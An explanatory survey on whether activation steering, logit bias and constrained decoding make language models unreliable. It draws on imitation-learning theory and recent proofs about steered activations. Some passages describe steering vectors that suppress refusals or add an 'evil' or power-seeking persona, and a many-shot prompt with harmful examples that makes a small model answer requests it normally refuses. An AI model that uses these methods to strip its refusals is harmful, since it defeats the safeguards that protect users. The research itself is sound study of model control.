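# Do activation steering, logit bias and constrained decoding make language models unreliable?

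## What are these interventions, and why might they make a model unreliable?

Activation steering, logit bias and constrained decoding are three ways to change what a language model writes while it runs, without retraining it. Activation steering alters the numbers the model computes internally. Logit bias raises or lowers the chance of particular words, and constrained decoding forbids some outputs outright. Developers use all three partly for safety: to make a model refuse dangerous requests, stop it refusing harmless ones, or keep a software agent within a company's rules. But each can also put the model in conditions that didn't occur in its training, and researchers disagree about how much this degrades the rest of its output.

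### How a model produces text

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how systems that run these models manage memory, divides the work into two phases. First the model processes the whole prompt. Then it generates one token per step, and each new token becomes input to the next step.

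Within a step, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers, its activation, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention mechanism, which lets the current token draw on earlier ones. It compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and uses the match to set how much of each earlier token's "value" vector to mix in. The model computes keys and values from activations and stores them in the attention cache (or KV cache) to avoid recomputing them at every step. At each step, it reads the whole cache and appends one new key and value per layer. Later steps read these entries but don't normally revise them. In a 500-token answer, the entry for the first token feeds into the choice of all 499 that follow.

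After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit $\ell_t$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p(t) = e^{\ell_t} / \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$, and the system picks a token, usually by sampling. Steering acts on the activations at an intermediate layer, while logit bias and constrained decoding act after the logits are computed and before a token is picked.

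### Activation steering

In its common form, steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at some layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Developers usually make $v$ by collecting two contrasting sets of prompts, recording the model's activations on each, and subtracting one average from the other. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes this difference-of-means vector as

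$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are activations on prompts that show the behaviour to suppress and the $b_j$ are activations on prompts that show the behaviour to bring out. Any single prompt is about something (bread, tax law), and its activation reflects that too. Averaging over many prompts should wash the topics out and leave the behaviour, though only if the two sets don't also differ in some other systematic way.

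Steering methods differ in how many prompts they use and where they add the resulting vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common ones. Activation Addition takes the difference in activations between one pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation, so the disturbance is much more persistent. There is no formula for choosing the layer or $\alpha$. Developers commonly try a grid of values and keep what works, according to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025).

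The most straightforward safety use of activation steering is to make a model refuse malicious requests. In the basic method, which *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes, developers subtract the mean activation on prompts that the model answers from the mean on prompts that it refuses, then add the resulting vector to the model's activations as it runs. Adding this vector on every prompt would make the model refuse harmless requests too, so several methods apply it selectively. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists some of them, including CAST, which checks the activations for a trigger pattern before steering, and AdaSteer, which varies the steering strength with the input. Steering can also reduce refusals. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

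### Logit bias

Logit bias adds a number $b_t$ to the logit of each chosen token $t$. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, adding to a logit multiplies the probability, up to the rescaling that makes everything sum to one:

$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\, e^{b_t}$$

OpenAI's API reference allows logit biases from −100 to 100. Because the bias acts through an exponential, a bias of 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 148, so a token with a probability of 0.1% rises to roughly 13%. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token, but OpenAI's help page warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. The same page uses a bias of 5 to get the word "microwave" into a sentence about reheating soup, and advises a smaller value if the model repeats the word too often. The word can repeat because the bias still applies after it has appeared.

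Logit bias also has a safety use, which is to control how often a model refuses requests. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to begin each refusal with one special token and every other reply with another. A developer can then use the refusal token's probability at the start of a reply to make the model refuse more or less often without retraining it. In their experiments, the system emitted the refusal token whenever its probability exceeded a threshold $T$, but they mention logit bias as an alternative. If the two special tokens hold nearly all the probability and the system always picks the likelier one after any bias is applied, a threshold of $T$ is equivalent to a bias of $\ln\frac{1-T}{T}$ on the refusal token, so $T = 0.2$ corresponds to a bias of about 1.4. This is an unusually gentle use of logit bias because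 it alters only one choice per reply, and fine-tuning has prepared the model for either outcome.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. With $A$ as the set of tokens that the rule allows at the current step,

$$p'(t) = \begin{cases} p(t) \,/ \sum_{u \in A} p(u) & t \in A \\ 0 & t \notin A \end{cases}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rule forbids the most likely one. The other two become 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their ratio of three to one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) describes this operation as adding minus infinity to the forbidden tokens' logits, which makes it the limiting case of logit bias. The set of allowed tokens changes as the text grows. Usually a parser, a program that tracks a formal grammar, takes the text so far and returns the tokens that could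 legally come next. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) note in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that the technique is widely used in both commercial and open-source tools, mostly to produce structured output.

In return, a developer gets a guarantee that a finite bias can't give. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits this guarantee to what the system can emit, so the output may still be wrong and generation may not finish.

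*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The system translates a written manual, such as one for booking business travel, into formal rules. Suppose the manual requires a distance check before any booking. Until the agent has made that check, the system sets the probability of tokens that would begin a booking call to zero, boosts tokens that would begin a distance check, and renormalises. On one benchmark, the share of tasks in which Llama 3.1 succeeded on all five attempts rose from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%, depending on the domain. These adjustments alone don't guarantee compliance, because they constrain each argument of a call separately and can let a forbidden combination through. The system therefore also checks the finished call before executing it.

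### Why developers don't simply retrain

Developers use these interventions mainly because they require fewer resources than fine-tuning. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds little computation. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) argues that fine-tuning needs its own training data and an expensive pipeline for each new task, whereas a grammar works with any model whose token probabilities the developer can access. The interventions are also flexible. Jain and colleagues wanted different users to have different refusal rates, and the usual alternative was to train a separate model for each. Because the weights stay the same, a developer can change the setting from one request to the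 next, or switch it off.

### The worry

A language model learned to predict the next token under particular conditions. Its activations were the ones that its own layers produced, and the text before it was ordinary text. Steering breaks with the former condition at every step where it applies, and any of the three methods can break with the latter. Nor does the disturbance stay where the developer put it, because every altered token becomes input to the next step. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the steered activation at position $i$ as

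$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, \tilde s_i) + \lambda v$$

Here $F$ is the model's normal computation, $\tilde s_i$ the current token, $\tilde r_{<i}$ the earlier activations and $\lambda$ the steering strength. The tildes show that steering has already altered the earlier activations and may have influenced the choice of the current token. The model computes from both, and then the steering vector is added again. If the model performs slightly worse in a slightly unusual context, it picks a slightly worse token, which makes the next context more unusual. Its training on ordinary text included few examples of recovering from such errors. Imitation-learning theory gives formal bounds on how fast they can grow.

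The attention cache makes this worse for steering in particular. Each layer computes its keys and values from the activation it receives (*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, 2026), so a vector added at one layer changes the entries that all higher layers store for that token. Switching steering off halfway through an answer leaves those entries in place. Belitsky and colleagues describe the change as spreading upward through the layers and forward into later tokens, until small changes compound into "oversteering". They offer this as an intuition, in support of a rival method that edits the cache only once. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes activations drifting from their natural range, and text becoming less fluent and more repetitive, as the strength grows or the intervention accumulates across tokens.

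A model with no intervention has a mild form of the same problem, called exposure bias, because it trains on text that others wrote but then has to continue text it wrote itself. Models still write long, coherent answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the simplest calculation of how errors accumulate, which gives every token an independent risk of error, fits poorly when models can refer back to what they have written.

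### Three claims inside the worry

People often confuse three claims about these interventions: that the activations are abnormal, that the text so far is abnormal, and that the output gets worse. The term "off-distribution" adds to the confusion because it can refer to either the activations or the text.

The concern about abnormal activations applies mainly to steering. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt would produce exactly the same internal states as a steered run. Possible prompts form a countable set of points in a continuous space, so adding nearly any vector, however small, produces a state that no prompt would. The theorem therefore applies even to a change too small to affect a single word of the output.

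Abnormal text and abnormal activations can each occur without the other. Logit bias and constrained decoding don't change the activations directly, so after they force a token, the model computes exactly what it would have if the same tokens had been in its prompt. Forcing a closing bracket that the model would have written anyway has no unusual effect, but forcing a token to which the model gave a one-in-a-million chance may make the text very odd. Steering can produce ordinary text from abnormal activations, such as an apologetic refusal generated from activations that no prompt could produce.

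A model is unreliable, in the sense used here, if its further output is measurably less coherent, capable or controllable than that of the same model without the intervention. Neither kind of abnormality is enough to show this, and in some cases the loss is small or absent. *VISPA* (2026), a system that steers models toward different human values, measured perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily. Steered text scored 16.05, against 13.98 for unsteered text. Belitsky and colleagues, who warn about oversteering, tested ordinary activation steering as a baseline on six small models and four reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 24 combinations and fell in 13, with a worst drop of just under four percentage points, though their search over settings presumably avoided the strengths that do serious harm. For constraints, *Constrained Decoding*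 (2026) argues that masking can improve the substance of answers as well as their form, because it moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones.

What an intervention is compared with can also determine whether it seems to help or hurt. On a second benchmark, in a banking domain, Anand and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 never passed all five attempts at a task without their system. With token masking and boosting plus written advice, it did so on 43% of tasks, but with written advice alone it reached 76%. The three setups ranked in the same order for all four models tested in that domain. Anand and colleagues warn that masks that don't match a model's own format for tool calls can cause unexpected tokens and harm performance.

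The argument that abnormal conditions worsen output depends on a further premise about how the model responds to them. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explicitly assumes that natural text produces activations near a surface, called the activation manifold, and that the model becomes less able to use an activation as steering moves it away from that surface. If so, a small push can adjust behaviour with little harm to general ability, while a large one degrades that ability. The assumption does not specify how large a push is too large, or whether many small pushes add up to a large one.

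## Does imitation-learning theory predict that small deviations compound?

Imitation learning is the study of how a program can learn a task by copying an expert. Its classical theory predicts that small deviations can compound, and that the damage may grow with the square of the number of steps. More recent theorems rule out that growth under conditions that language models only partly meet, and experiments on language models have given conflicting results about how much of it occurs.

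### Behaviour cloning and the quadratic bound

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy an expert. Someone records each situation the expert faces during the task (the state) and what the expert does in it (the action). The learner then trains to predict the expert's action from the state, without acting itself. The result is a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state.

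Language models learn from text in the same way. The state is the text so far, and the action is to append the next token. In teacher forcing, the standard training method, a model predicts each token of a human-written text from the tokens that precede it in that text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is behaviour cloning with a particular loss function. Theorems about behaviour cloning therefore apply to language models trained this way, as far as the theorems' assumptions hold.

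The weak point of cloning is that training measures error on states the expert reached, while the learner's own actions decide which states it will reach. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain few examples of steering back from the verge. A learner that drifts towards the verge has little to go on when it gets there. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell turned this into a bound in 2010. Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the expert's states, and each of the $H$ steps costs between 0 and 1. Then the learner's total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ exceeds the expert's by at most $H^2\varepsilon$:

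$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + H^2\varepsilon$$

Roughly, the chance of at least one mistake in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, and one mistake can spoil at most $H$ steps. A low $\varepsilon$ does not limit the mistakes that follow the first one, because $\varepsilon$ is measured only on states that the expert visits.

This is a worst case, but some problems do show quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. Under their formula, a learner with a 1% error rate in training is expected to make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that cloning error in robotic control can grow even faster,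 as $2^H$, just as a small displacement would if it doubled at every step.

### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and Bagnell next developed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) with Geoffrey Gordon. It trains the learner on states that the learner itself reaches. The first round is plain cloning. Then the learner performs the task, mistakes included, and the expert labels every state it visited with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. If a car drifts to the verge in the first round, the training data for the second includes examples of steering back.

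Ross and colleagues prove a different bound for a policy trained this way. Leaving out small terms, it is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + u H \varepsilon$$

The error rate $\varepsilon$ now averages over the learner's own states, and one factor of $H$ has become $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to length. If a single wrong action can spoil every later step, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the growth is quadratic again.

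The literature calls this property recoverability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it in terms of reward instead of cost:

$$\mu = \max_{x,a,h}\Big[\,Q_h^{\pi^\star}\big(x,\pi^\star_h(x)\big) - Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x,a)\Big]_+$$

Here $Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$ and letting the expert take every later step. The bracket is the expected reward lost by taking the wrong action instead of the expert's, with negative values set to zero, and $\mu$ is the largest such loss anywhere in the task. A task with high recoverability therefore has a *low* $\mu$.

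A misspelt word does little harm to the rest of a text, but a false premise in the first line of a proof can invalidate the whole proof. A language model normally can't delete a token it has generated, so it can recover from an error only by writing more, such as a correction, a retraction or a new attempt. An open-ended answer leaves room for that, but a format that accepts only a single number doesn't.

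### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, and at each step on the good path it has a 1% chance of leaving it. Let $p$ be that chance, $r$ the chance per step of returning once off the path, and $b_h$ the probability of being off the path at step $h$. Then

$$b_h = (1-r)\,b_{h-1} + p\,(1-b_{h-1}), \qquad b_0 = 0$$

Adding up $b_h$ over all steps gives the expected number of bad ones.

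| Chance per step of returning | Bad steps out of 100 | Bad steps out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 | 114.3 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 30.7 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.9 |

If the model cannot recover from a slip, doubling the length of the run triples the expected number of bad steps. The number would nearly quadruple if slips were rarer, but at 1% per step, the share of bad steps is already so high by the end of the shorter run that it has less room to rise. If the model has any chance $r$ of recovering at each step, the share of bad steps levels off at $p/(p+r)$, where $p$ is the chance of a slip. With $r$ at 20%, that share is 4.8%. Once it levels off, the number of bad steps grows in proportion to length.

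Both bounds are consistent with the table. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $H = 100$, the quadratic bound allows 100 bad steps out of 100, so it rules out nothing. With a 20% chance of returning at each step, an excursion lasts five steps on average, so $u$ is about 5. The second bound is then $5 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 5$, close to the 4.6 in the table.

But the 20% depends on both whether the task permits a return and whether the learner knows how to make one. Recoverability covers only the first condition, because it is defined with the expert taking over after the slip. DAgger teaches the learner how to return by giving it practice in the bad states it reaches itself.

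### When training removes the dependence on length

For more than a decade the usual reading was that cloning suffers quadratic growth and interactive methods like DAgger avoid it. Foster and colleagues showed that the square is not inherent in cloning. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which adds up $\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid x)}$ over every action in the demonstrations and which is also the standard loss for training language models. If the expert never randomises and the class of policies that the learner can represent includes the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

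$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class and $R$ the most reward that one run can earn. $H$ doesn't appear. If every step earns its own reward, $R$ can be as large as $H$ and the loss grows linearly, which still beats the square.

This is because log loss, summed over a demonstration, fits the probability of the whole sequence. If a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in 1% of runs, the chance that none of 1,000 demonstrations reveals a departure is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, however long each run is. Until the first disagreement, a run is identical whether the learner or the expert is in control, so the chance of ever disagreeing is the same in both cases. Good performance on the expert's states therefore carries over to the states the learner reaches on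 its own.

This is consistent with the worked example. A learner with a 1% chance of error at each step leaves the path in 63% of 100-step runs, so a few demonstrations would expose it. The theorem shows how much data it takes to rule out a given error rate, but it doesn't reduce the harm that error rate causes in a model that has it.

The conditions are demanding. One is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise, $\log|\Pi|$ tends to grow with $H$, and DAgger can keep its advantage. Another is that the expert doesn't randomise, but people writing text often do. With a randomising expert, error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and if every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $H^2$. This quadratic growth can occur even with interactive methods, although a condition similar to recoverability makes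 it linear again.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments, giving the learner the same architecture as the expert so that it could represent the expert's policy. Longer runs did not make the learner noticeably worse in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. They did make it worse at closing a string of open brackets in the right order, which is the task most like writing. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer bracket strings need a more complex expert. As a rough check, they found that the size of the expert network's weights rose with length.

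### When the model can't represent the expert

The condition that language models most clearly fail is that the class contains the expert. No current model can represent exactly the process that produced its training text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens then. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$, which is zero when two probability distributions over whole sequences are identical, and ask for a guarantee of the form

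$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^\star) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi,\pi^\star) + \text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}$$

The minimum is the error of the best model in the class, and $C$ is how many times larger the trained model's error may be. For ordinary next-token training, $C$ is at least of order $H$ even in well-behaved cases, and in the worst cases no finite $C$ works. A modified loss brings $C$ down to order $H$, up to logarithmic factors. Provably, no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, including those used by interactive methods, can do better in general. A different estimator achieves a constant $C$ but is impractical to compute.

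*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) settled the open question of how much of this amplification a fast algorithm could avoid for one simple family of models, those with two possible tokens and a linear score. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that returns a model from the family and achieves $C$ of order $\sqrt H$ or better. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such algorithm can beat $\sqrt H$ across all dimensions. For a 100-token text, ignoring constants, $\sqrt H$ amplification means a factor of 10 instead of 100.

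Jiang and colleagues also show that error can grow with length without compounding. In their example, a single parameter serves two contexts. The common context calls for fair coin flips, while the other, which occurs once in $H$ texts, calls for all ones. Because log loss is summed over every token, the rare context contributes enough loss to set the parameter, and the fitted model tilts every coin flip in the common one. At $H = 100$ the tilt is from 50% to about 52.5%, which is hard to see in one token but adds up to a real difference over the text. The tokens in this example are independent of each other, so early mistakes cannot cause later ones, and getting worse on longer texts does not necessarily mean that a model has drifted.

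Imperfect demonstrations cause a separate problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$ at each step. To match the clean expert from recordings alone, a learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, roughly the inverse of the chance that a demonstration contains no noise. This factor is nearly 40,000 when $\eta = 10\%$ and $H = 100$. If the learner acts and the noisy expert labels the states it reaches, the number needed becomes polynomial in $H$, which revives the case for DAgger-style training on different grounds from the original ones. In the paper's test, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and produced only noise after that. Cloning learned nothing from over a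 million interactions, whereas the paper's interactive method reached perfect accuracy.

### Do language models compound their own errors?

The best-known pessimistic argument is Yann LeCun's, from 2023. If each token has probability $e$ of being wrong, then $n$ tokens are all correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At $e = 1\%$, a text of 69 tokens is more likely than not to contain an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes the assumption that errors are independent and points to evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a sequence. The formula also has no term for recovery from an error. Although the argument is about compounding, the formula has no term for one error making the next more likely either.

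Arora and colleagues tried to measure compounding directly. They gave the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each passage up to 512 tokens. At every step they compared its next-token probabilities with those of a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, that stood in for the expert. Accumulated error grew faster than length, at a rate they describe as near-quadratic. Error was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation when the model always took the most likely token, 39% higher with plain sampling, and 25% higher with sampling from flattened probabilities. The rule for picking tokens does not affect the model's error on human text, so they attribute the difference to the contexts that the model wrote for itself.

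Those percentages are small for quadratic growth. At the worst-case rate, the total over several hundred tokens would have been hundreds of times the level without accumulation. The highest total they measured, for a search method that tracks several candidate texts at once, was 1.7 times that level. The measurement is also uncertain, because the stand-in expert was trained on ordinary text and may score GPT-2's stranger continuations badly. Still, *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap, also widening with length, in another model, which learned to imitate a larger one.

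He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They reasoned that if a model's own text makes its later text worse, replacing the earlier text with human writing should improve what comes next. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia a prefix of 20 to 60 words, written either by humans or by the model itself, and scored the next 20 words. The human prefix improved automatic scores by about 1% at most, and the advantage didn't grow meaningfully with prefix length. Human raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave 3.61 to continuations of 60-word human prefixes and 3.59 to continuations of the model's own.

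They then damaged the prefix. Shuffling its words lowered scores by 6% for short prefixes and 10% for longer ones, and replacing 30% of the words with random ones lowered them by around 10%. But after a shuffled prefix, the drop in scores shrank as the model wrote more of its own text. He and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that it offsets whatever harm exposure bias does.

The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues used plain sampling and short texts. The excess error that Arora and colleagues found grew almost linearly with length, so if it reached 39% at full length under plain sampling, it would have been only about 5% at 60 tokens. That is not far from the 1–3% that He and colleagues found when they compared next-word predictions on the two kinds of prefix. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, had argued that the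 dispute was misdirected because a model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under teacher forcing, which makes exposure bias a failure to generalise to contexts outside the training data. The later theorem by Foster and colleagues formally supports that view.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and writing fluent prose is an easy test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its value in a supplied dictionary and added that value to a running sum. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, then checked whether its addition at turn 100 was correct, regardless of whether the previous total was. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which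 were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, did worse when it had some.

A model that predicts likely continuations may follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake because that is the likely continuation, not because the record is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. It would also explain why size doesn't help, since larger models are better at predicting continuations. Reasoning does help. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept a stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to complete tasks, or because the system removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers. In models that didn't reason, deleting the history reduced the problem.

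The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that when a model only had to add one to a counter each turn, the count stayed accurate under conditions where the running sum had failed.

### What carries over to a steered model

These theorems concern learning errors, the gap between what a model learned and what its expert would do. A steering vector is a deliberate disturbance that the developer adds at every step, and a model that had learned its training text perfectly would be just as exposed to it. The theory's reassuring results therefore have little bearing on steering, because more demonstrations shrink a learning error but don't shrink $\alpha v$. The discouraging results on models that can't represent their expert don't apply either, since they describe how training selects the wrong model from a class.

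The quadratic inequality would hold if we treated the unsteered model as the expert and the steered one as the learner, but it would be too loose to be useful. If steering changes one token in a hundred over a 500-token answer, the bound allows 2,500 errors, which is more than the number of tokens in the answer. This approach would also count every intended change as an error, including a refusal that the developer wanted.

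The theory does supply a mechanism, and how much harm it does depends on recoverability. The formal definition of recoverability assumes one wrong step followed by correct behaviour, but the step after a steered step is usually steered too. In practice, the harm therefore depends on how often the steered model leaves good behaviour and how often it returns while the steering continues. If steering in the worked example doubles the chance of leaving from 1% to 2% and halves the chance of returning from 20% to 10%, the long-run share of bad steps rises from 4.8% to 16.7% and then stays there. The damage per token keeps climbing until almost every token is bad only if steering makes returning impossible. The theory can't determine which of these happens in a real model, so quality has to be measured against length, both with the steering left on and with it switched off partway.

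Logit bias and constrained decoding are closer to the original setting when they intervene rarely. After a forced token, the model runs normally on text it might not have written, which is nearly the situation that the definition of $\mu$ describes. The damaged prefixes of He and colleagues and the planted errors of Sinha and colleagues approximate this situation reasonably well, and the results suggest that a model recovers fluency more readily than accuracy.

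The counterpart to DAgger's remedy is to train the model on the states that the intervention produces. Jain and colleagues' refusal tokens are a small example, because fine-tuning had prepared the model to continue from either first token. Many current models also learn partly from their own output, through reinforcement learning or distillation in which a teacher scores what the student writes. These models are no longer trained purely by behavioural cloning, so they may recover from their own mistakes better than the classical theory suggests. But their training output normally comes from runs without steering, so it gives them practice in recovering from the mistakes they make when unsteered.

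## Does steering produce internal states that no ordinary text would produce?

Strictly speaking, steering does produce internal states that no ordinary text would produce, as Mishra and colleagues proved. But their proof covers steering of any strength, so it doesn't establish that steering does harm. Whether it does depends on how far the steered activation is from normal ones and how later layers process it. Several experiments suggest that when steering is moderate, later layers counteract part of the change.

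### Why no prompt matches a steered state

The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which shows that two different prompts produce different activations with probability one, given that training began from randomly chosen weights.

Both results rest on a fact about real-analytic functions, which are so smooth that a Taylor series reproduces them near every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero almost nowhere, so a random input has no chance of landing on one of its zeros. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, computes activations that are real-analytic in its weights $\Theta$, provided that its built-in non-linear functions are real-analytic too. The widely used GELU function is. Mishra and colleagues define a collision function

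$$g(\Theta, v) = \lVert r'_k - \tilde r_i \rVert^2$$

where $r'_k$ is the ordinary activation at position $k$ of one prompt and $\tilde r_i$ is the steered activation at position $i$ of another. The function is zero only where the two match. With no steering ($v = 0$) it compares two ordinary activations, and the earlier result shows that these differ for at least some weights. So $g$ isn't zero everywhere, and random weights combined with a random steering vector have zero probability of producing a match. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so the chance of matching any of them is zero as well.

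Another theorem covers difference-of-means vectors, which are not random but computed from the model's own activations. It shows that steering with such a vector doesn't reproduce an ordinary prompt's activations if the vector was built from at least two prompts on each side. (With only one prompt on each side, A and B, a match is easy, because adding the difference between A's activation and B's to B's activation gives A's.) In the last theorem, an adversary can choose a vector that forces a match with some other prompt at one position, but the activations still almost surely diverge at the next position.

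The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which could in principle make two different activations coincide. The theorems also assume that nobody chose the initial weights to cause collisions, which seems a safe assumption.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They steered with two vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that adds an "evil" persona, and used ten prompts for each. Their search algorithm, SipIt, tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches the target, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt.

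The researchers then had the algorithm take the nearest token wherever it found no exact match. The resulting tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model answered that prompt just as it would have without steering.

SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, the researchers put up to 64 harmful questions with compliant answers before the test question. With 32 or more of these examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to answer questions it would normally refuse, as it did under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added, and were closest with none. The two methods seem to produce similar behaviour through different internal states. Several other searches for a matching prompt also failed, though no search can cover every possible prompt.

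### Unreachable does not mean far away

The theorems don't give the distance between steered activations and those a prompt can produce, and that distance can be too small to affect the output. For a fixed preceding text, the logits vary continuously with the activations. So if the system always picks the most likely token, and that token leads the runner-up by some margin at every step, weak enough steering will leave the whole answer unchanged, even though no prompt could produce any of the activations in that run.

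The nearest-token search doesn't settle the matter either. It may seem reassuring that steered activations stay closest to those of the original prompt, but this would happen even if they were very far from it. Let $h$ be the original activation and $h'$ the activation that a different token would have produced. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the difference between them, then

$$\lVert h + \alpha v - h' \rVert^2 = \lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + \lVert \alpha v \rVert^2$$

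which is always more than $\lVert \alpha v \rVert^2$, the squared distance to the original. The original token therefore stays nearest at any strength. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are close to perpendicular, so the search may say more about the direction of the push than about its size. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered activations come to natural ones for future work.

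### The activation manifold and validity decay

*Why Steering Works* turns its assumption that activations become less usable away from the activation manifold, which it calls "validity decay", into a formula. It supposes that stronger steering moves activations further away on average, and models their average validity at steering strength $\alpha$ as

$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-k}$$

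with separate constants for positive and negative strengths. Validity peaks at $\alpha_0$, where the steered activation meets the manifold, while $L$ and $k$ control how quickly it falls on either side. If $\alpha_0 = 0$, $L = 4$ and $k = 1$, validity is 99% at a strength of 0.2, 50% at 2 and 20% at 4. The curve is flat near its peak, so weak steering costs almost nothing. That flatness comes with the formula, which the paper adopts as a convenient choice and doesn't derive from the way a model works.

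To test the formula, the researchers used pairs of answers that differ in the target concept, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the model's preference for the concept. Their sum measures what the paper calls utility, the model's ability to give a valid answer of either kind. The theory predicts the log-odds of each:

$$\text{utility} = \beta D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{preference} = (a\alpha + c)\,D(\alpha) + d$$

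Preference should rise in proportion to steering strength while validity stays near one, and then preference should level off or collapse. Utility should only decline as steering moves the activation away from the manifold. The fitted curves accounted for 97–99% of the variation in utility and 93–99% of the variation in preference on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with steering vectors for psychopathy, power-seeking and other concepts.

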